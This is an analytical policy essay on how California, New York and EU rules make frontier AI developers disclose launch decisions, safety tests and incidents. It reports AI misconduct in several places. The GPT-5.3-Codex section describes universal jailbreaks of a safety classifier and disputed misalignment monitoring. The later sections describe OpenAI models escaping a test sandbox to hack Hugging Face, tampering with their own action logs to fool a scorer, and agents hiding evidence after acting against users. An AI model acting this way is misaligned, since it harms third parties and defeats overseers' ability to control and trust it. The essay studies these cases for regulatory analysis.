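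*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) is more relevant because it examined launch documents themselves. It compared recent reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but each also had gaps. All were weak on examples of the test questions and on the exact conditions under which the developer tried to draw out the model's best performance. Without knowing those conditions, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a safe model or from too little effort in testing.

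*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal test systems, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry and judged that Anthropic provided more information on some points than OpenAI or Google. Outsiders can therefore often confirm that a company reported a test, but they rarely have the means to repeat it.

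### Redactions and summaries

Some gaps in a transparency report are lawful, because a developer may redact the report under the same rules as its framework. Those rules require the developer to describe what it removed and keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Legislature did not specify when the five years begin. If they begin at publication, the hypothetical developer must keep anything it redacts from its March 1, 2027 report until March 1, 2032.

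The retention rule has limited use because a large developer only has to publish summaries. If the invented developer writes a 200-page internal assessment and publishes a five-page summary, it can argue that it removed nothing from a published document, so the rule doesn't require it to describe or keep the other 195 pages. A visible redaction is therefore more useful to an investigator than a summary with no redactions, because it shows that specific information exists, what it concerns and that the company has to preserve it.

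### Why a false claim is riskier than silence

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. New York has the same two prohibitions. California makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believes that the tests are finished but never asked the people running them, saying so would be in good faith but probably not reasonable.

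Suppose again that the invented developer's outside experts were only ten days into their four weeks when the model went on sale. The company could describe this in three ways.

| What the company writes | Did it break its framework? | Did it make a false or misleading statement? |
|---|---|---|
| "We completed the four weeks of testing that our framework requires." | Yes | Yes, unless the exception applies |
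| "Outside experts tested our safeguards before release." | Yes | Arguable: true, but it leaves out the missing 18 days |
| "Testing was unfinished at launch and will continue for 18 days." | Yes | No |

The false claim is a second violation, with written evidence of it on the company's own website. The honest account avoids that violation but gives the attorney general proof of the first. The vague sentence is the safest for the company because outsiders can't see that anything went wrong. Omitting its test results altogether would break the duty to summarise them, but the company can stay silent about most other things with little legal risk.

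On the risk in the first row, the law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading statements or disclosures may now bring civil liability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that outsiders can find it hard to confirm a report on internal use beyond what the developer chooses to disclose, but sees "only weak incentives to mislead". That is probably right about outright lies, but developers have a much stronger incentive to write the second sentence in the table instead of the third, and the false-statement rule does little to change that.

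The good-faith exception is part of the subdivision on false statements and does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore escape liability for claiming that it complied but still be liable for not complying.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's allegation that the company had launched the model without safeguards its own framework required.

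The document to check is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, because OpenAI did not publish its separate legal framework until May 2026. The Midas Project treated the older framework's commitments as binding under SB 53. In the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework but did not dispute the framework's legal status.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is detailed, and a reader can match most of the framework's main promises to something in it.

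| Promise in the framework | Evidence in the system card | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Results from three cyber benchmarks and from outside testers | When OpenAI's advisers reviewed the results |
| Have strong safeguards against misuse before public release | 3,526 hours of attacks on a key safeguard; the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient | The date of that finding |
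| Have strong safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI concedes would not be adequate for a formal Safeguards Report | A Safeguards Report on internal use |
| Publish the reasoning behind the decision to deploy | An explanation of why OpenAI accepts the remaining risks | Who in the leadership approved the launch |

On misuse, OpenAI disclosed more than the law requires, including its advisers' conclusion and some unfavorable test results. Testers attacking its "Safety Reasoner", a system that blocks dangerous cyber requests, found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeated the block on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and it worked on roughly 78% of requests when given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the six jailbreaks from its own campaign "not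 blocking", saying it had other layers of defense, and promised to fix them.

A reader can't call that an override, because the framework has no maximum number of jailbreaks and OpenAI's advisers found the safeguards good enough. But comparing versions, the fourth step of the procedure, reveals a weakness. The two main attack campaigns were run on earlier models, beginning in December 2025 on GPT-5.2-thinking and ending in January on GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged this but thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly.

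#### The disputed promise

The Midas Project's complaint concerned the third row of the table, on misalignment safeguards. These protect against a model that works against its developer, for instance by deceiving it or sabotaging its research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, because it had passed the thresholds on all three benchmarks and the company could not rule out that it was that dangerous. For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

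At the start of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it acknowledged that it reviewed its internal monitoring only after the event, so the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

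OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. In the same row of the framework, the column describing the risk refers to a model that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the danger depends on autonomy, it makes some sense for the safeguards to depend on it too. But the column listing the safeguards has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one argument OpenAI might make that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. On that approach, a company that relies on a model's lack of autonomy still has to make the case that the model lacks it.

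The Midas Project's reading is therefore the stronger one, though by less than some critics thought. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed with him. The fairest guide is probably *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary written when the framework came out, long before anyone had a stake in the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the text as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of such models, but qualifies this with the word "probably".

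Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its own experts. Other results in the system card are mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still getting new results after tens of hours of work on cyber tasks, and OpenAI itself took some results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyberattacks by Irregular, a security company, which is good evidence for OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument was largely of that kind.

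The disputed safeguards apply to large-scale use inside the company, so the public launch on February 5 did not by itself trigger them. OpenAI confirmed in the card that it was using the model internally, but did not say when that use began or how many people were using it. If large-scale use had started in January, any breach would have started before the launch.

#### OpenAI's reply and what followed

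OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If a court adopted The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken its framework and would need the good-faith exception to cover its public statements, including this one. It has a decent argument that it acted in good faith, because it published its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring on launch day. It would be harder to settle whether that interpretation was reasonable.

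The Midas Project drew much of its evidence from the same candid disclosure. If OpenAI had left the passage on internal monitoring out of the system card, the group could only have pointed out that the card didn't mention misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI might have replied that they existed but were confidential.

California's attorney general has not publicly settled the matter. In February, the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute revived in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) mentions no ruling on the February complaint, but it quotes The Midas Project's founder, who argued that a model able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The hack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model,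 so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

By then the disputed promise had probably lost its legal force. Since May 28, OpenAI's framework for SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not include the promise. The promise was still in the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan's July article described as voluntary. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

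## What the EU requires developers to tell the AI Office

Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice must explain to the AI Office how they decided to release a model. The explanation goes in a confidential Model Report, so the public normally doesn't see it. Neither California nor New York requires developers to publish who approved a launch, and OpenAI did not disclose this in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

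### The binding law and the voluntary Code

Three articles of the AI Act bind every developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code.

- Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will.
- Article 53 applies to general-purpose models more widely. The developer must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
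- Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

None of these articles makes release depend on a safety review. Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough, who decides, or whether the developer has to report its reasons before a launch. A company that released a model with plainly inadequate safeguards could be in breach, but the Commission would have to rely on very general wording to make that case.

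*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Its ten commitments include a rule on when a developer may release a model. It is the only one of the Code's three chapters that concerns severe risks.

The Code is voluntary, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act, nor does a company necessarily breach the Act by breaking a commitment. The Code still matters in practice because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against companies that adhere to it will focus on whether they are keeping their commitments. The EU postponed several other AI Act deadlines in 2026, but the law firm Cooley notes that the dates for general-purpose model duties and the AI Office's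 enforcement powers did not change.

In September 2026, the signatory list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign before the Commission named the first signatories. Companies that don't build models with systemic risk can leave out the safety chapter, so a small company's name on the list doesn't show that it accepted the safety commitments.

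Meta still has to comply with Article 55. A company that hasn't signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work.

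The Code is therefore the standard even for companies that rejected it, but a company can report in its gap analysis that it doesn't follow part of the Code. Meta could tell the Office that it has no rule against releasing a model whose risks it hasn't found acceptable, describe what it does instead, and leave the Office to decide whether that is enough. The Code's deadline for reporting on each new model also wouldn't apply to Meta.

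### Before the launch: acceptance criteria

A signatory must first write a framework, as in the American states, but the EU version must cover more of the release decision. The company must explain how it will determine whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk and estimate when its models will reach the next level. It must also disclose whether anyone outside the company, including a government, has a say in whether it proceeds.

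The company has to define "tiers" based on what a model can do for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company then adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, users who get around the safeguards, and improvements in the model after the assessment.

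The Code does not fix how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could define the same tier, and one could treat it as a reason to stop while the other only adds a filter. Their discretion has some limits, because each company must justify why its criteria keep the risks acceptable, and signatories accept that the text should serve the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A framework that classed every tier as acceptable would surely fail these requirements. Most real frameworks will be far less extreme, and the Code gives the AI Office little to measure them against.

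OpenAI's public framework, for example, defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It defines none for manipulation, the fourth risk for which the Code requires tiers. The public document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, so the full version may contain the missing tiers. If it doesn't, OpenAI has not kept its commitment to define them. Only the AI Office can check this from outside the company.

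The company must confirm its framework, meaning that everyone who needs to approve it has done so, within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the launch. It must send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The same applies to every update, which must come with a changelog giving the reasons for the changes.

This is much faster than the states' 30-day notice. If the invented developer shortened its test on April 1, 2027, and launched a model on April 8, the AI Office would have the new framework by launch day. The Office could also object that the company confirmed the new rule one week before launch instead of two, although the Code doesn't make clear whether the two-week deadline covers updates.

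At least once a year, the company also has to assess its adherence, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment. A company that overrode its own rule should therefore record that. But no measure requires the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the Office would have to know to ask for it.

### The decision whether to proceed

Under Commitment 4, signatories will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a duty to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable.

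If the company doesn't find the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment from the beginning. California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

Companies are usually most reluctant to promise this part of a safety gate. The Code is weaker on the other two parts, because it lets the company set the standard for passing and choose who decides whether the standard is met. If the framework gives that job to the chief executive, the person who most wants the launch may also be the one who judges the risks acceptable.

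### What the Model Report must contain

Before it puts a model on the market, a signatory must complete the full risk assessment and write a Model Report. Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", is the most useful part for investigating a launch. It requires the company to give "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also describe "how the decision to proceed" was made, including whether outsiders' views informed it and whether and how external evaluators' findings informed it.

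The rest of the report contains the evidence. The Code requires it to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so a company can't report only the tests that went well. The company must also describe how it tried to draw out the model's best performance and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The STREAM comparison found public reports weak on both points.

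| | Public report in California and New York | Model Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | A summary | All relevant results, with samples |
| Why the company accepts the risks | Nothing | A detailed justification, including safety margins |
| What would undermine that view | Nothing | The foreseeable conditions |
| How the company decided to release | Only steps that its own framework requires | A description, including any outside influence |
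| Outside testers | The extent of their involvement | Their available reports and their effect on the decision, or the reason why there were none |
| Internal recommendations and dissent | Nothing | Nothing explicit |

The last row shows a serious gap. Samwald and colleagues required a "detailed" justification of the risks but only "a description" of how the company made its decision. The invented developer could write that "the executive committee reviewed all the evidence and approved the launch", which would be true even if the chief scientist had argued against it. The AI Office could object that this hardly describes how the committee decided, but a company could still leave out the disagreement without lying.

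The company can redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it, not for commercial reasons. This exception might matter for nuclear weapons, since OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study that risk outside a classified setting. An American developer might have test results on that risk that it can't legally show a European regulator.

### Who is responsible inside the company

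Several of the public frameworks don't make clear who can stop a launch. Under Commitment 8, signatories must assign four responsibilities and describe the allocation in the framework they give to the AI Office. The Code includes a model arrangement:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
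- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and has charge of the risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the process is adequate and reports to the board or an equivalent body.

If a company adopts this arrangement, the AI Office will presume that it has met the requirement. Companies can choose a different arrangement that suits their structure.

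Separating the chief risk officer from the product side is a safeguard because it gives someone senior a reason to deliver bad news. But the Code doesn't require that officer's consent to a launch or give the board committee an express veto, and a committee can "oversee" a decision by hearing about it afterwards. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this allocation of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

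OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary, based in Dublin, as the provider of its models in the EU, and makes that subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". For details of how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, which lets the company's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations. The AI Office might reasonably ask whether the subsidiary's directors have ever seen one of these recommendations before a launch, and whether they could keep a model out of the EU if the leadership had approved it.

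### Deadlines, updates and records

A company must submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It may submit the report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the company's reasons for proceeding with the release, but the test samples and technical descriptions may come later, in the full report.

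For the invented developer, which launches on March 1, 2027, the main dates would be:

| Date | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| February 15, 2027 | Confirmed its framework, unless its Article 52 notice makes this due earlier |
| February 22 | Given the AI Office the framework, if it confirmed it on February 15 |
| March 1 | Finished the full risk assessment and delivered the Model Report, or be ready to send the interim version without delay |
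| March 22 | Delivered the full report, if it used the whole delay |
| September 1 | Updated the report, if the model is still among its most capable and no exception applies |
| March 1, 2037 | Kept its documentation of the model's evaluations and safeguards until at least this date |

The AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before March 1. A company can deliver its Model Report on the morning of the launch, so the Office may first read about a doubtful decision after customers have started using the model.

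The update rules are stricter and more specific than the states'. A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The examples include further training, new tools and more computing power while the model is running. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before offering the changed model on the market.

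Under the Code, it therefore doesn't matter whether Google's February 2026 Deep Think update ran on a new model or just used more computing time. If the gain was large enough to undermine the earlier justification, Google, which has signed the Code, should have updated its Model Report before releasing the new mode. Outsiders can't check whether it did.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Under OpenAI's slightly looser version, the company will decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception doesn't include the word "materially",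 and it also requires that the model's tendencies and the tools available to it have stayed the same.

The Code's record-keeping requirements go well beyond California's duty to keep redacted material for five years. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the launch. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to launch after a failed test would be a key decision. However, the ten-year rule comes before the passage on key decisions, and it isn't clear whether it covers them. Signatories don't have to keep these records in one place, so an investigator may have to reconstruct a decision from emails and meeting notes.

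### When a company needs outside evaluators

The Code generally requires outside testing, whereas in California and New York a large developer can lawfully report that no outsiders tested its model. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, and give them enough access, information and time. "Independent" means the evaluators don't depend on the company financially or operationally and reach their own conclusions. The AI Office has held a workshop on what this should mean in practice, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

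Under one of two exceptions, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if it tried early to find qualified ones, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the absence in its Model Report.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. The reference model is normally one that has been through the full process, but any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing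 model. A developer's most powerful new model should rarely qualify, because it will usually beat its predecessors on the benchmarks.

Under this exception, the company also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly update or publish a summary. If a launch had no outside testers and no public summary, an investigator should therefore find out which reference model the company used and compare the benchmark scores.

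### What the public gets to see

Commitment 10 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and the safeguards. It can leave out why and how the company decided to proceed, so the most revealing part of the report can stay with the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential.

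Companies don't seem to publish anything called a Model Report summary. The nearest equivalents are documents they were already publishing for other purposes. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, points to the company's system cards and its two frameworks as support for the Code. Google DeepMind publishes evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its Gemini 3 Pro report, for example, explains that the company's work on cyber risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

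These documents can be informative about tests and safeguards, but even candid ones like the GPT-5.3-Codex card are much less informative about decisions.

The public versions of the frameworks are easier to find. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has not written a separate compliance document. It also finds Google's latest framework clearer than earlier versions about when the company reassesses a new version of a model.

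Experience with another EU duty suggests that a conditional duty to publish won't achieve much by itself. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, whether or not this would reduce any risk. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that even the existing summaries were very hard to find. The researchers came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's more or less by accident. Companies have far more room to argue about whether they must publish a Model Report summary at all.

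### Would the AI Office learn of an override?

Suppose the invented developer has signed the Code, its outside experts break the model's safeguards, the chief scientist records a fail, and the chief executive launches the model anyway. The wording of the company's framework largely determines what the AI Office learns.

If the chief scientist's verdict is decisive under the framework, the launch breaks the Code's release rule. The company must submit the failed test's results and justify the risks as acceptable in the same report. It would be very hard to do that honestly without revealing the override. The company could instead mislead the regulator, but that is much riskier than leaving a sentence out of a system card, because the regulator can demand the underlying records and impose fines.

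But if the framework lets the chief executive make the determination, the company can report that the experts defeated the safeguards, that it plans to monitor users closely, and that the chief executive judged the remaining risk acceptable. The report could be true and might even comply with the Code. The AI Office would know about the failed test, but it might not know that the chief scientist had recorded a fail unless it asked for the records of key decisions.

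An unfinished review would be harder to hide from the Office than from the public. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, the same as the invented developer's four weeks. The Model Report also has to describe the resources testers had, so it should show if the experts had only ten days. A missing review would be even more obvious, because the company would have no results to submit. The company could avoid much of the process only by claiming that the model was similarly safe to an older one, and it would have to justify that claim.

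If the company had weakened its own rule, the Office would have both versions of the framework and the changelog, but no independent standard for deciding whether the new rule was too weak.

Samwald and colleagues describe finding the best methods for ensuring safety as an evolving challenge, so the case for flexible rules applies here too. The AI Office can also compare several companies' criteria and results, which no outsider can do, so in principle it could notice when one company accepts a risk that the others would not.

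So far, that comparison looks difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concludes that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the Office. Their methods, baselines and formats differ so much that it is hard to compare results across companies. It also finds limited visibility into how companies escalate and respond to worrying findings before a launch, when an override would happen.

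## Confidential reports on internal use and safety incidents

A developer may make its most important decision about a model weeks before launch, when it first lets its own staff and software use the model. Launch documents can omit this decision because the developer does not have to publish them until a third party gets access. Even then, the developer does not have to disclose when internal use began or who approved it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned a promise about large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's system card gave no start date for that use.

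Some models are never launched. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that primarily drove the incident was an internal research prototype "not intended for release". OpenAI would therefore never have had to publish a transparency report on it.

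The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The May 2026 study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, the agents also hid evidence of what they had done.

Officials in California and New York receive two kinds of confidential reports. Large developers summarize the risks from internal use, and all frontier developers report certain serious incidents.

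### Summaries of internal-use risk

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to OES in writing.

The word "any" weakens this duty. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments, so a company that made none in a given quarter apparently has nothing to summarise. The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain or require the company to send one before staff start using a model.

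Suppose the invented developer tests in early January 2027 whether its new model evades monitoring. The model fails the test, and the chief executive lets the staff use it anyway. If the company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, OES will hear about the test on March 31, thirty days after the public launch. The company could argue that sending them every six months is reasonable, in which case OES would hear on June 30.

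The summary should disclose the failed test, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public documents. But the company doesn't have to add that the chief executive went ahead anyway. An OES official could infer this only by learning from another source that staff were already using the model.

The public will not see the summary, because SB 53 exempts it from the California Public Records Act and requires OES to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". The law lets OES share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. SB 53 therefore does not expressly give the attorney general, who enforces it, access to the filing most likely to contain evidence of an internal override.

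New York handles this better. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), large developers there must also send summaries every three months, and the DFS office must limit access to them. It may still share them with other agencies, including the state's attorney general.

Confidentiality is useful because a candid account of how a model got around a company's monitoring could help an attacker, but it also makes compliance hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10, 2026, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

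### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weight theft:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
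- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has suffered harm, but summaries of the law often leave it out. For example, the California Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

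A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of OES. On its reporting form, OES must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain" description, and must ask whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Members of the public can file reports too, so a company attacked by another company's model could file one.

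New York covers essentially the same four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report them, the same period that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set, according to ZwillGen. New York is also more specific about when that period starts, which is when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, a company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating. That argument is much weaker in New York, where strong evidence is enough to start the 72 hours.

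The EU Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, covers more harms and sets deadlines that vary by harm. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must analyse the root cause, including any failure of safeguards.

| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
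| Faster deadline | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same, and the 72-hour report is still due | None beyond those above |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having enough facts to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Is an override reportable by itself? | No | No | No |

An override isn't reportable under any of the three regimes because each defines an incident by what a model or an intruder did, or by the harm that followed. If the hypothetical developer's chief scientist records that the model failed its safety review and the chief executive launches it anyway, the company has no incident to report that day. If the model later helps someone cause a catastrophe, the company must report that, but in California it could do so in a few plain sentences without mentioning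 the failed review. The EU's root-cause analysis would reveal more, since a safeguard that failed its test before launch is an obvious part of the cause.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His conclusion is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of incident.

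Weight theft and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. On the most natural reading of the law, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and nothing made public about the intrusion comes near that. The intrusion does match other parts of the definition. OpenAI's models did two things on the law's list of relevant conduct: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Damage to "intangible" property also counts, so stolen data could qualify.

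The deception clause is much harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, found that the agents had worked hard to make illegitimate answers look genuine to the test's automated scorer. The agents' efforts included a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

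The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in its deception clause and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates it by reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether models would falsify their own records.

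OES could still defend its conclusion. The agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, which is arguably not one of the "controls or monitoring" the law covers. OES could also doubt that the deception, rather than the hacking, demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable, but OES made neither in its two reported statements. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings on the logs. Given the evidence available since then, the deception clause may well have applied, and OES should explain which of the clause's requirements was not met.

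Its later reply to Mission Local was more general. A spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and it is sensible because reports of ordinary data breaches would bury the few that matter. But it is not an ordinary breach when a company's own models escape its control and attack someone else.

Under the EU Code, the intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The Commission's planned investigations may settle this point.

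#### How the facts became public

The public learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

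OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident publicly before any of the three regimes would have required a report. If all three deadlines had run from July 20, its reports would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California. A New York official could have argued that the deadline ran from an earlier date, since the alert came on July 19 and OpenAI later conceded that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

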